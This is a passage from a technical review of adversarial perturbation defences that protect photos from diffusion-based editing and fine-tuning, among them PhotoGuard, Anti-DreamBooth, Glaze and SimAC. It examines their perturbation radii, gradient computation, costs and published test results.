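The diffusion attack compares the finished edit with a target image:

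minimise ‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖², with the same limit on δ

Here f is the whole process, from the encoder through all the denoising steps to the decoder. The prompt is part of f, so the perturbation can counteract it too. In the wedding example, no suits appeared.

The difficulty is computing the gradient. With K denoising steps, generation is a chain:

z_(k−1) = s_k(z_k, x + δ), for k = K, K − 1, …, 1

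where s_k is one denoising step and z_0 goes to the decoder. An inpainting model, which redraws part of a photo and keeps the rest, receives the kept part at every step. The photo therefore affects the result K times over, and its gradient is the sum of K contributions, each of which has to pass back through all the later steps. Backpropagation normally stores the network's intermediate results from every step until it needs them, so memory use grows in proportion to K.

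Salman and colleagues generated their edits with 100 steps. Backpropagating through the full process caused memory problems even on their largest GPU, a 40 GB A100, so they backpropagated through only a few steps. *Disrupting Diffusion-based Inpainters with Semantic Digression* (Son, Lee and Woo, 2024) reports that they used four steps to generate the whole image. The perturbation is thus optimized on a rough version of the edit but has to work on a much longer generation.

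Even this shortened version needs 25 GB of memory and 19 minutes per image, according to Son and colleagues. *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization* (2023) lists 6.2 GB and 21 seconds for PhotoGuard, and 16.8 GB and 878 seconds for "PhotoGuard+", evidently the diffusion attack. By those figures, the diffusion attack takes about 42 times as long as the encoder attack.

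Memory use can be reduced. *DiffAttack* (2023), which attacks classifiers that use a diffusion model to clean their inputs, runs the process forwards and backwards one segment at a time instead of storing all of it. Its memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps, though this was on the tiny images of CIFAR-10. Time would still be a problem for photos. If the time grows in proportion to the number of steps, 19 minutes for four steps becomes about eight hours for 100. Video is harder still. To run the diffusion attack as a baseline, *Immune2V* (2026) had to cut 17 frames to one and use ten denoising steps.

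### Radius, step size and iterations

For both attacks, Salman and colleagues list a radius of 16/255, a step size of 2/255 and 200 steps, which is 25 times the minimum of eight needed to reach the limit. Son and colleagues write PhotoGuard's limit as an L2 norm, but the original formulas and settings specify L-infinity.

The printed pseudocode wouldn't keep the image within that radius. It clips δ correctly, but at each step it subtracts the whole accumulated δ from an image that already contains the earlier changes. A pixel whose gradient never changes sign would have moved by 2/255, 6/255, 12/255 and 20/255 after the first four iterations. This is probably a slip in the write-up. The code for Salman and colleagues' interactive demo clips the image itself to within the radius of the original.

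The demo runs the encoder attack with slightly different settings. Its radius is 0.12 on the −1-to-1 scale, or 15.3/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. It takes 200 steps, and the step size shrinks from about 1.3/255 to almost zero. It starts from a random perturbation, whereas the pseudocode starts from zero.

### Averaging over noise draws

Generation begins with random noise, so the same photo and prompt give a different edit, and a different gradient, each time. A sign computed from one run may be wrong for the next. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionGuard*, accordingly write PhotoGuard's objective as an average over noise draws:

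minimise the average over n of ‖f(x + δ; n) − x_target‖²

Salman and colleagues' own formula does not average over repeated draws, and their pseudocode generates one image per step and uses the sign of that image's gradient. The code may still average, since the demo departs from the pseudocode and the diffusion attack has a separate notebook.

Suppose five noise draws give slopes of +0.3, −0.1, +0.2, −0.1 and +0.2 for one pixel. The average is +0.1, but a single draw would have given the wrong sign two times out of five. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, while the computation required grows in direct proportion to that number. Son and colleagues average seven gradients per step in their method, DDD. They draw its timesteps from a narrow range around 720, so the averaging is almost entirely over noise.

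Small steps partly average out the noise without extra computation, provided each step uses fresh noise. If a pixel's slope has the right sign in 60% of draws, steps of 2/255 move it in the right direction by an average of 0.4/255 each. At that rate, it moves the full 16/255 in about 40 of the 200 steps.

Averaging several noise draws at one timestep reduces error because they all estimate the same gradient, but adding another timestep changes what is being estimated, for better or worse. The gradients at t = 100 and t = 700 belong to different losses, so they may disagree even when each is known precisely. The timestep with the larger gradients counts for more in their average. The diffusion attack doesn't average over timesteps in this sense, because it follows one generation through its steps and computes a single gradient for the whole process.

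### The test on 60 edits

Salman and colleagues tested PhotoGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They made 60 edits of various images with different prompts, then compared each edit of a protected photo with the edit of its unprotected version. As a control, they added uniform random noise "of the same intensity" to the photos.

| Added to the photo | FID | SSIM | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 82.57 | 0.75 | 19.2 dB |
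| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 | 14.9 dB |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 | 13.6 dB |

FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the statistics of neural network features in two sets of images, and is zero when they match. In this test, a higher FID and lower SSIM and PSNR mean the protection changed the edits more. FID is unreliable for sets as small as 60 images, but all three measures give the same ranking.

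The direction of the perturbation matters as well as its size. The two attacks use the same radius, step size and number of steps, yet their effects differ, and random noise has much less effect than either. This fits the linear estimate for classifiers, in which random noise has very little effect.

The random-noise control is a little too weak, though. Uniform noise has an RMS amplitude of only 0.58 of its radius, against about 0.8 for ordinary PGD in Li and colleagues' runs. If "the same intensity" means the same radius, the noise was probably about 3 dB fainter than the perturbations. Random changes of exactly +ε or −ε would have been a stricter control. The difference in strength may explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

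Random noise also changed the edits more than Salman and colleagues suggest when they call the results almost identical to edits of unprotected images. The PSNR of 19.2 dB for random noise corresponds to a typical difference of about 28 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale, compared with 46 for the encoder attack and 53 for the diffusion attack. Small changes to the input evidently grow during generation, whatever their direction.

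The diffusion attack outperforms the encoder attack by less than its extra computation might suggest. Their average SSIM scores differ by 0.08, while scores vary by about 0.1 from image to image, so the difference in averages is probably real, but the two attacks overlap on many photos. The gap may be small because both attacks depend on the encoder. Peng and colleagues describe later work that found the encoder vulnerable and the denoising network robust, even to larger perturbations. The diffusion attack's gradient also passes through the encoder, so its advantage may come from finding the changes to the latent that most damage the finished edit.

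### Different edits and failed edits

A low similarity score shows only that protection changed the edit, and the changed edit could still be a convincing fake. Salman and colleagues therefore also measured how well the edits matched their prompts, using CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. The diffusion attack lowered the match. They didn't run this test on the encoder attack, so only example images support the claim that its edits still follow the prompt.

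Son and colleagues got the opposite result on 381 pairs of images and prompts. Edits of photos protected by PhotoGuard followed the prompt slightly better, with an average CLIP score of 0.278, compared with 0.258 for unprotected photos. In their explanation, PhotoGuard disconnects the new part of the picture from the kept part. That could leave the model freer to follow the prompt, so the edit might look wrong next to the original face but still depict what the user asked for.

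The choice of random seed also favours the defence. For each photo, Salman and colleagues searched for a seed that gave a realistic edit, then reused it on the protected version. This isolates the effect of the perturbation. But someone who had only the protected photo would search for a seed that worked on that photo, and the test doesn't show how often they would succeed.

### Visibility at 16/255

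Salman and colleagues describe their radius as large enough to disturb the image but too small for people to notice. They didn't ask viewers whether the change was visible, and they report no PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS between the protected photos and the originals.

The radius gives a rough estimate of the distortion. At 16/255, the PSNR cannot fall below 24.0 dB. If the signs were random from step to step, the perturbation would use about 0.61 of the radius, for a PSNR of 28.3 dB. The true PSNR for the perturbed area probably lies between these values, which is a lot of distortion for a photo that is supposed to look untouched. Peng and colleagues cite later researchers who object that perturbations of this kind remain visible.

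Choi and colleagues measured how much protection PhotoGuard loses at a smaller radius. They tested it on 42 images with ten prompts each, using CLIP directional similarity, which measures how well the change from photo to edit matches the change from the photo's caption to the prompt. A larger drop in similarity means better protection. "Known mask" means the user kept exactly the region for which the owner had built the perturbation.

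| Radius | Lowest PSNR the radius allows | Drop, known mask | Drop, new masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 24.0 dB | 3.23 | 0.99 |
| 12/255 | 26.5 dB | 2.61 | 0.97 |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 2.15 | 0.65 |
| 6/255 | 32.6 dB | 1.22 | 0.72 |
| 4/255 | 36.1 dB | 0.63 | 0.51 |

With the known mask, halving the radius from 16/255 to 8/255 keeps two-thirds of the effect, which seems worthwhile because the change is fainter. Protection drops quickly below 8/255. Choi and colleagues gave every method 90 seconds of optimisation on an H100 GPU, so PhotoGuard might do somewhat better with more time.

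According to PetaPixel's *‘Photoguard’ Stops Your Pictures Being Manipulated by AI* (2023), Salman expects better protection for higher-resolution images because they have more pixels to change. This is consistent with the linear estimate for classifiers. Shrinking every photo to 512 × 512 before editing, as the demo does, would remove much of that advantage.

### Other masks and other models

The last column of the table is more worrying for an owner than the loss at small radii, because the owner can choose the radius but not the outline that someone else will draw. Choi and colleagues drew the new masks around the same face or object, with a slightly different outline. At 16/255, that change alone cut the drop from 3.23 to 0.99, which is smaller than the drop at 6/255 with the known mask.

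The owner of an image also can't choose which model someone uses to edit it. Salman and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion 1.5, and they warn that protection may not carry over to later models or survive cropping, filters and rotation. Evidence on Stable Diffusion 2 is mixed. Choi and colleagues built perturbations on an inpainting model derived from version 1.2 and show examples in which PhotoGuard's protection disappears on version 2. In Son and colleagues' test, perturbations built on version 1.5 gave an SSIM of 0.65 on version 2.0, nearly the same as the 0.63 for perturbations built on 2.0 itself. They didn't include random noise as a control, so some of that effect may not come from the gradient.

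In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) consider PhotoGuard effective against open-source editors but found that its protection does not transfer to the commercial editors GPT-Image, Gemini or Grok.

Salman and colleagues propose a policy for keeping photos protected against future models. Developers would offer a service that perturbs people's photos, and would train each new model to respond to existing perturbations as it would to a planted backdoor. A photo protected today would then stay protected, but only against models whose developers agreed to take part.

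## Anti-DreamBooth: what a larger radius buys and costs

Anti-DreamBooth targets fine-tuning, unlike PhotoGuard, which targets editing. Le and colleagues aim to spoil any DreamBooth model trained on the protected photos, so that its pictures are of very poor quality, contain no recognisable person or show the wrong one. They tested five radii and measured both the change to the photos and the effect on the trained model. Choi and colleagues compared radii for PhotoGuard too, but measured only the effect on its protection, not the change to the photos.

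### Training a surrogate while perturbing the photos

The best perturbation would make the finished DreamBooth model as bad as possible at reproducing the person. Finding it exactly would require training a new model for every candidate perturbation, and one training run took Le and colleagues 15 minutes on an A100. They approximate it by perturbing each photo to raise a surrogate model's ordinary training loss on that photo.

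Their simpler method, FSMG (fully-trained surrogate model guidance), trains one surrogate on clean photos of the person and runs 100 PGD steps against it. But the model to be spoiled will learn from perturbed photos, so it may end up quite different from this surrogate. Their main method, ASPL (alternating surrogate and perturbation learning), therefore updates the surrogate and the perturbations in turn:

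1. Copy the surrogate and train the copy briefly on a separate set of clean photos of the person.
2. Freeze the copy and run a few PGD steps on each photo to be protected, raising the copy's loss.
3. Discard the copy and train the surrogate itself on the newly perturbed photos.
4. Repeat from line 1.

*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* runs ASPL as a baseline and lists 50 rounds, each with three training steps and six PGD steps, for a total of 300 PGD steps per photo. The step size is 0.005 and the default radius is 0.05, so a pixel value needs at least ten steps to reach the limit.

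Each PGD step draws one random timestep and one random noise sample per photo, which gives a poor estimate of the average gradient over all timesteps. Taking the sign makes the estimate worse, because a draw with a very weak gradient moves the pixels just as far as one with a strong gradient. Weak gradients are common at large t, and a later method, SimAC, tries to avoid them by choosing its timesteps. ASPL relies on its 300 small steps to average out some of the error.

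### Which scale the radius is on

The Anti-DreamBooth paper leaves the pixel scale unclear, but its code converts pixel values to the range from −1 to 1 before perturbing them and clips the perturbed image to the same range. The default radius of 0.05 is therefore about 6.4/255, and each PGD step moves a pixel value by about 0.64/255.

The published PSNR provides a check on this. The gap between the measured PSNR and its floor, the lowest value that the radius allows, gives the share of the radius used:

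share of the radius used = 10^((floor − PSNR) / 20)

At the default radius, Le and colleagues measured a PSNR of 34.56 dB. If the radius is on the −1-to-1 scale, the lowest possible PSNR is 32.0 dB and the root-mean-square change is 0.75 of the radius. On the 0-to-1 scale, those figures would be 26.0 dB and only 0.37. A fraction that low would be hard to explain, since even steps with random signs would use about 0.6 of the radius.

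### Protection and distortion at five radii

The main test used 50 people from VGGFace2, a dataset of varied face photos. Le and colleagues protected four photos of each person, trained a model on them and generated 30 images per prompt. The results below are for ASPL, with images generated from the training prompt, "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is the made-up word for the person. The floors follow from the radii, and the shares from the formula above.

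| Radius | In units of 1/255 | PSNR floor | PSNR | Share of the radius used | LPIPS | FDFR | ISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | – | – | – | – | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 46.0 dB | 48.74 dB | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 0.03 | 3.8 | 36.5 dB | 38.42 dB | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 32.0 dB | 34.56 dB | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 12.8 | 26.0 dB | 28.77 dB | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
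| 0.15 | 19.1 | 22.5 dB | 25.97 dB | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

A radius of 0.01 gives almost no protection. It allows a change of 1.3/255, which an ordinary image file would round to 1/255. The generated images do get worse: BRISQUE, an automatic quality score that is higher for worse images, rises from 15.6 to 33.0. But the face detector still finds nearly every face, and the faces still resemble the person.

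Protection begins at a radius between 0.01 and 0.03. Over that interval, FDFR (the share of images without a detectable face) rises by about 0.14 for each additional 1/255 of radius. The gain per 1/255 falls to 0.07 between 0.03 and 0.05, 0.02 between 0.05 and 0.10, and less than 0.01 after that. Distortion keeps growing throughout. Going from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the PSNR by 5.8 dB and nearly doubles LPIPS, but raises FDFR only from 63% to 76%.

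FDFR alone makes the larger radii look slightly less protective than they are, because the faces still detected also resemble the person less. *Fast and Strong Image Protection* combines the two measures into a likeness score, (1 − FDFR) × ISM, where lower means better protection. For the averages in the table, the score is 0.59 without protection, then 0.53, 0.21, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03 as the radius grows. By this score, doubling the default radius removes more than half of the remaining likeness. Someone with a lot to lose might accept the extra noise for that reduction.

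The share of the radius used is fairly stable, so the radius is a good guide to distortion for this method. The share is lowest at a radius of 0.15, perhaps because pixel values need at least 30 steps of 0.005 to reach that limit, and because values near black or white can't move the full distance in both directions.

### How far the result depends on the photos

The radius at which protection begins varies between photos. Le and colleagues repeated the test on CelebA-HQ, a dataset of high-quality celebrity portraits, and ran FSMG on both datasets. The table shows FDFR for the same prompt.

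| Radius | ASPL, VGGFace2 | FSMG, VGGFace2 | ASPL, CelebA-HQ | FSMG, CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

A radius of 0.03 provides much of the protection on VGGFace2 but very little on CelebA-HQ, where most of the gain comes between 0.03 and 0.10. Le and colleagues suggest that the perturbations have a weaker combined effect on CelebA-HQ because its photos vary less in pose and quality. An owner who picked the radius from the VGGFace2 results could end up with portraits that are visibly noisier but hardly protected.

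The choice between ASPL and FSMG matters less than the radius. The two are nearly equal at a radius of 0.03, and FSMG has a slightly higher FDFR on CelebA-HQ at the default radius. ASPL's alternating training helps most on VGGFace2 at 0.05 and on CelebA-HQ at 0.15, but even there it helps less than a typical increase in radius.

Including clean photos can weaken the protection more than using a smaller radius does. On VGGFace2 at the default radius, replacing one of the four protected photos with a clean one lowered FDFR from 0.63 to 0.50. Replacing two lowered it to 0.29, which is less protection than all four protected photos gave at a radius of 0.03. Replacing three lowered it to 0.08. Most people already have unprotected photos online, so those photos may be a bigger problem for them than the choice between radii of 0.03 and 0.05.

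The protection also depends on the training prompt. When the model's user chose "t@t" instead of "sks" as the made-up word, FDFR fell to 0.34, although ISM was still low at 0.30. JPEG compression and blurring also weaken the protection considerably.

### The same change on skin and in hair

The radius sets the same limit for every pixel, but people notice the same change more easily in some parts of an image than in others. At the default radius, the root-mean-square change is about 4.8/255. If the pixel values in a patch of smooth skin have a standard deviation of 2/255, adding uncorrelated noise at 4.8/255 raises it to about 5.2/255, so the noise is stronger than the skin detail. In a patch of hair with a standard deviation of 30/255, the same noise raises it only to about 30.4/255.

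PSNR is the same for both patches because it depends only on the size of the change, but SSIM differs. With the usual constants, the part of SSIM that compares contrast and structure would be about 0.75 for the skin and 0.99 for the hair.

Results from *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* fit this explanation. The paper compares nine existing protection methods at the same radius on CelebA-HQ faces and WikiArt paintings. For every method, PSNR is slightly lower on the paintings, so their pixel values changed slightly more. But LPIPS is also lower, so the paintings look less different from their originals than the faces do. LPIPS is 0.221 on faces and 0.144 on paintings for Anti-DreamBooth, and 0.226 and 0.115 for PhotoGuard. Brushwork probably hides part of the noise, though the two sets of images also differ in other ways.

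The changes made by Glaze, a protection tool for artists, are also more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, according to the University of Chicago team that developed it. The team reports a large improvement in version 2.0 but is still working on the problem.

### Limiting the change in appearance

*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) aims to stop people from copying an artist's style by fine-tuning a model on the artist's work. It perturbs an artwork so that its features move towards those of a different style. To control visibility, Glaze limits LPIPS instead of the largest pixel change, so a pixel can change a lot if the change blends in with its surroundings. Clipping enforces an L-infinity limit, but no equally simple step enforces an LPIPS limit, so Glaze adds a penalty to its loss whenever LPIPS exceeds the chosen level, p.

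Shan and colleagues highlight an LPIPS level of p = 0.05 for Glaze. In the Anti-DreamBooth results, LPIPS was 0.01 at a radius of 0.01 and 0.12 at 0.03, so Glaze's level falls in the range where protection for faces is only beginning. The comparison is rough because LPIPS depends on the images and on the network that computes it. Spoiling a style may also take a smaller change than hiding a face.

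Unusually, Shan and colleagues surveyed the people who would use the protection, reaching 1,156 members of the artist community. Of the artists, 92% found the changes small enough not to disrupt the value of their work, and 93% rated the protection as successful. Shan adds, in UChicago News' *UChicago scientists develop new tool to protect artists from AI mimicry*, that quite a few artists chose the highest level available because losing their style would be devastating.

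These surveys measured how much change artists would accept, rather than how much they could see. Artists who fear for their income may put up with noise that would bother someone posting a holiday photo. Anti-DreamBooth has no comparable evidence. Le and colleagues ran a study with 40 participants, but it covered the generated images. Out of six images per person, the average number of good quality fell from 4.72 to 0.42, and the average number with the right identity fell from 3.70 to 1.16. Nobody rated how visible the noise was in the protected photos, so it is unclear how an LPIPS of 0.21 looks to their owners.

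### Making the changes look natural

Another approach keeps the L-infinity limit but looks for changes that resemble natural image content. Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, do this with a method called Diff-PGD, which they tested on image classifiers. Each iteration has four parts:

1. Add some noise to the current image and have a diffusion model remove it.
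2. Compute the classifier's loss on the denoised image.
3. Pass the gradient back through the denoising steps to the image before denoising.
4. Take a sign-gradient step on that image and project it back inside the radius.

Denoising removes much of the fine noise that ordinary PGD adds, so a change raises the loss only if it remains after denoising. At 16/255, with ten steps of 2/255, ordinary PGD produced high-frequency noise that was largely unrelated to the picture's content. The changes from Diff-PGD were smoother and followed local detail.

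Xue and colleagues also showed 87 participants ten photos, each in its original, PGD and Diff-PGD versions, and asked them to pick every image that looked realistic. Participants picked the Diff-PGD images more often than the PGD ones. Most knew little about adversarial perturbations, so they were more like ordinary viewers than researchers would be.

The comparison may not be at equal radii, though. Diff-PGD produces one image before its last denoising pass and another after it. The first stays within the radius but is noisier. The second looks realistic but isn't clipped to the radius afterwards. Denoising can also alter parts of the photo unrelated to the attack. It seems fair to conclude that people prefer smooth changes to fine noise at roughly this level of distortion, but not that an image kept strictly within 16/255 can look natural.

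Computing gradients through the denoiser also takes a lot of memory and time. With three denoising steps, Diff-PGD used about 20 GB and took ten seconds per image. Replacing the denoiser's gradient with a constant cut this to about 4 GB and five seconds, and the attack still fooled ResNet-50 on nearly every image. An attack on a diffusion model can't succeed just by changing a class label, so the same trade-off may be less favourable for protected photos.

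### When a larger radius does not help

The radius only sets how far the pixels may move, so whether the movement is useful depends on the loss. *RotGuard*, a recent defence, protects faces well against some tools but poorly against DreamBooth at the same radius. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) compute its gradients on a version of IP-Adapter, a tool that copies a person's face from a reference photo without fine-tuning. Their loss disrupts the angles between internal features, which they found matter more for identity than the features' size.

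Xiong and colleagues compared radii of 4, 8 and 16/255. They chose 8/255 because the smallest left too little room to disrupt the features and the largest risked visible distortion. RotGuard clips images to the range from 0 to 1, so this is a full 8/255, somewhat more than Anti-DreamBooth's default of 6.4/255. The SSIM is 0.886 and the PSNR is 33.3 dB, which puts the share of the radius used at 0.69. More iterations would probably add little. In a run of 1,000, the loss rose quickly for the first 150 and levelled off after about 200. Xiong and colleagues stop at 100 to save time.

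At this radius, RotGuard lowered ISM from 0.564 to 0.244 for the standard IP-Adapter, but only from 0.636 to 0.574 for DreamBooth. Anti-DreamBooth roughly halved ISM on VGGFace2 with a smaller radius. The tests used different photos and face-recognition networks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap between the two reductions for DreamBooth is large, probably because Anti-DreamBooth's surrogate goes through DreamBooth training and RotGuard's doesn't.

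Two of the six rival methods that Xiong and colleagues tested, DeContext and IDProtector, have PSNRs of 29.3 and 28.5 dB, below the 30.1 dB floor for 8/255. These methods must therefore have changed some pixel values by more than RotGuard was allowed to. RotGuard still beat both on IP-Adapter.

A poorly chosen loss can leave a perturbation weak for its radius, even when the surrogate goes through DreamBooth training. Le and colleagues tried targeted versions of ASPL and FSMG, which pull the model's output towards an image of someone else. On VGGFace2 at the default radius, FDFR stayed at 0.07, the same as without protection, and ISM fell only from 0.63 to 0.57 or 0.58.

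*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* offers an explanation for this kind of failure. It works with the residual, r, which is the noise that the model predicts minus the noise actually present. Fine-tuning tries to make the residual small, since its loss is ‖r‖². The defender picks a target image and computes its average residual, r_t, then pushes the residual of each protected photo, r_p, in that direction. There are two ways to do so. Exact matching minimises the squared distance between the residuals:

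‖r_p − r_t‖² = ‖r_p‖² − 2⟨r_p, r_t⟩ + ‖r_t‖²

The middle term, an inner product, rewards a residual that points towards the target. But the first term is the fine-tuning loss itself, so minimising the whole expression also does some of the fine-tuning's work for it. The alternative is to maximise the projection of r_p onto r_t:

⟨r_p, r_t⟩ / ‖r_t‖

This projection is unrelated to the clipping step in PGD. Suppose the residual has only two components, with r_p = (2, 6) and r_t = (3, 0). Exact matching moves r_p towards (3, 0), which lowers the fine-tuning loss from 40 towards 9. Maximising the projection raises the first component as far as the radius allows, but does not favour reducing the second, because the projection does not depend on it.

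The table compares the two on CelebA-HQ faces, using the likeness score described above. The paper appears to give its radii on the −1-to-1 scale, so the second column halves them. Several of its baselines have PSNRs around 35 dB even though they start from random noise, which alone would lower the PSNR to about 31 dB at a full 12/255.

| Radius in the paper | Probable limit per pixel value | Exact matching: length of residual | Exact matching: likeness | Projection: length of residual | Projection: likeness |
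|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 40.5 | 0.406 | 40.5 | 0.406 |
| 2/255 | 1/255 | 38.6 | 0.434 | 43.0 | 0.405 |
| 4/255 | 2/255 | 36.9 | 0.464 | 46.0 | 0.338 |
| 8/255 | 4/255 | 34.5 | 0.457 | 49.8 | 0.134 |
| 12/255 | 6/255 | 33.2 | 0.360 | 52.1 | 0.069 |
| 16/255 | 8/255 | 32.5 | 0.316 | 53.7 | 0.035 |

With exact matching, a larger radius makes the residual shorter, and up to 8/255, models trained on the perturbed photos reproduced the person slightly better than models trained on clean photos. The test covered only ten people, so that improvement may be due to chance, but there is clearly no protection. With the projection, every increase in radius helps. Protection starts at about 2/255 and is strong by 4/255, close to where it starts for Anti-DreamBooth on VGGFace2.

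A long residual doesn't protect photos well by itself. Anti-DreamBooth and AdvDM raise the loss without choosing a direction for the error. In the same PGD procedure at 12/255, AdvDM's loss gave the longest residual, 57.4, but a likeness of 0.346, only a little below the 0.406 for unprotected photos. The proposed reason is that undirected errors differ from photo to photo, so the model doesn't learn any one of them consistently, while a common target gives all the photos the same error. Le and colleagues hoped for the same benefit from their targeted versions but didn't get it, possibly in part because their code uses a squared error.

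The new loss also does better at equal visibility. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* uses it to train a network that produces a perturbation in about a second. In a test on 20 people, with its output scaled down to a PSNR of 35.1 dB, the network lowered the likeness from 0.443 to 0.084. Anti-DreamBooth lowered it only to 0.311 at 34.8 dB, where the change is slightly more visible. These tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. This setup may put Anti-DreamBooth at a disadvantage, since its FDFR on CelebA-HQ was also low, at 0.16, in Le and colleagues' own test with version 1.5. Still, a slightly larger radius probably wouldn't close the gap.

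## SimAC: choosing the timesteps with strong gradients

ASPL, the main Anti-DreamBooth method, draws a new random timestep for every PGD step. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2023) found in *SimAC* that this wastes steps, because the gradients that reach the photo shrink as t grows. They recorded Anti-DreamBooth's gradients at each timestep. The largest, mean and median absolute values all fall with t, and the number of values below 10⁻¹⁰ rises sharply at high t. They argue that PGD steps at those timesteps do almost nothing to raise the loss. SimAC therefore draws only from timesteps with strong gradients.

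### Why the gradients shrink

For one noise draw, the loss is ‖r‖², the squared length of the residual. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the clean latent is

gradient = 2 · √ᾱ_t · Jᵀr

where J holds the slopes of the network's prediction with respect to its noisy input. The encoder then carries this gradient back to the pixels. The factor √ᾱ_t, the image's weight in the noisy mixture, falls almost to zero as t grows. The residual also tends to be small at large t. The input is then almost pure noise, so the network can predict the noise by nearly copying its input.

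Wang and colleagues explain the decline in terms of frequency. High frequencies are fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel, and low frequencies are broad areas of light and dark. They had the model reconstruct a photo from noisy latents and compared the result with the original. The differences were mainly in the high frequencies for t between 0 and 100 and in the low frequencies for t between 700 and 800, so the model deals with fine detail at small t and layout at large t. An ordinary sign-gradient perturbation is mostly fine noise, so it can disturb the model at small t but has little effect on the layout.

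That seems right for the perturbations PGD usually finds, but an L-infinity limit doesn't require fine noise. Brightening one cheek by 8/255 and darkening the other by the same amount also stays within a radius of 8/255, and that change would probably still have some effect on the model's output at fairly large t.

### The greedy search

Before the main run, SimAC narrows the range of timesteps:

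1. Draw five timesteps at random from those that remain, starting with the full range of 1,000.
2. Compute the gradient on the photo at each one and add up its absolute values.
3. Delete the interval from 20 below to 20 above the timestep with the smallest sum.
4. Take a sign-gradient step on the photo, using the timestep with the largest sum.
5. Repeat until about 100 timesteps remain, or for at most 50 rounds.

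Suppose the draws are 120, 340, 480, 650 and 910, and gradients shrink steadily with t. The search deletes the timesteps from 890 to 930 and takes its step at t = 120. The first interval it deletes is centred in the lower half of the range only if all five draws fall there, which has a probability of 1 in 32. The search therefore tends to delete large timesteps first, leaving mostly small ones.

Each round removes at most about 40 timesteps, so getting down to 100 timesteps takes at least 23 rounds and 115 gradient computations. The maximum of 50 rounds takes 250 gradient computations. ASPL then runs as before but draws only from the remaining timesteps.

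Wang and colleagues also give a proof that the deletions raise the average gradient size, assuming that some timesteps have zero gradients. Only experiments can show whether larger gradients lead to better protection.

### The added feature loss

SimAC also changes the loss. It adds a term for the distance between the network's internal features on the perturbed photo and on the original:

L = ‖n − n_θ‖² + λ · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

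Here f is the set of features from chosen layers in the decoder half of the denoising network, computed at the same timestep, and λ is 1. PGD raises the whole sum. Wang and colleagues visualised the features and found structure in the early decoder layers and texture in the later ones. They chose layers 9, 10 and 11 so that the new term would also target fine detail.

The choice of layers made little difference. Four groups of layers, from the earliest to the latest, gave FDFRs within four percentage points of each other on every prompt. The last group did slightly better overall, which Wang and colleagues take as support for their analysis. But if the term worked mainly by disrupting fine detail, the early layers should have done clearly worse.

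The main results combine the search with the feature loss. In the supplement to the 2024 conference version, Wang and colleagues vary the radius and the feature layers but don't test the search without the feature loss. The improvements below therefore can't be attributed to the choice of timesteps alone.

### Results at a radius of 16/255

The main test used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and about 50 people from each of two datasets. Both methods ran for 50 epochs, each with three surrogate training steps and nine PGD steps, or 450 PGD steps in total. The results below are for CelebA-HQ. A lower ISM means the detected faces look less like the real person.

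| Prompt | FDFR, Anti-DreamBooth | FDFR, with SimAC | ISM, Anti-DreamBooth | ISM, with SimAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of sks person" (training prompt) | 77.28% | 87.07% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| "a dslr portrait of sks person" | 86.80% | 96.87% | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| "... looking at the mirror" | 42.86% | 91.90% | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| "... in front of eiffel tower" | 56.26% | 66.19% | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The largest gain by far is on the mirror prompt, which neither method used to build its perturbations. On VGGFace2, FDFR also rises more on the mirror prompt (from 45% to 90%) than on the training prompt (from 65% to 80%). The gain on new prompts matters because the owner of a photo can't know what someone will ask for. But when the person fine-tuning the model also replaced the made-up word "sks" with "t@t", SimAC's FDFR on the mirror prompt fell from 92% to 31%.

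The radius of 16/255 may be smaller than it looks. The *SimAC* code is heavily based on Anti-DreamBooth's, which uses pixel values from −1 to 1. If SimAC kept that range, each value can change by only 8 levels on the 0–255 scale, slightly more than the 6.4 levels of Anti-DreamBooth's default.

SimAC doesn't generally let the owner halve the radius. In a separate test, SimAC at 8/255 had an FDFR of 64% on the mirror prompt, well above Anti-DreamBooth's 43% at 16/255, but Anti-DreamBooth at the larger radius did better on the other three prompts.

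SimAC can also modify AdvDM, the earlier method that raises the training loss at random timesteps. This raised FDFR on the mirror prompt from 35% to 74%. On the training prompt, FDFR rose only from 70% to 72%, while ISM rose from 0.32 to 0.45. The faces that were still detected therefore looked more like the real person, so protection on that prompt probably got worse.

### Fewer epochs, but additional gradients

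SimAC did about as well after 20 epochs as Anti-DreamBooth did after 50, averaged over the four prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to stronger gradients. Over 50 epochs, the mean absolute gradient was 3.36 × 10⁻⁶ for Anti-DreamBooth and 1.23 × 10⁻⁵ for SimAC, 3.7 times as large. Some of this increase may come from the feature loss's gradient rather than from the timestep search.

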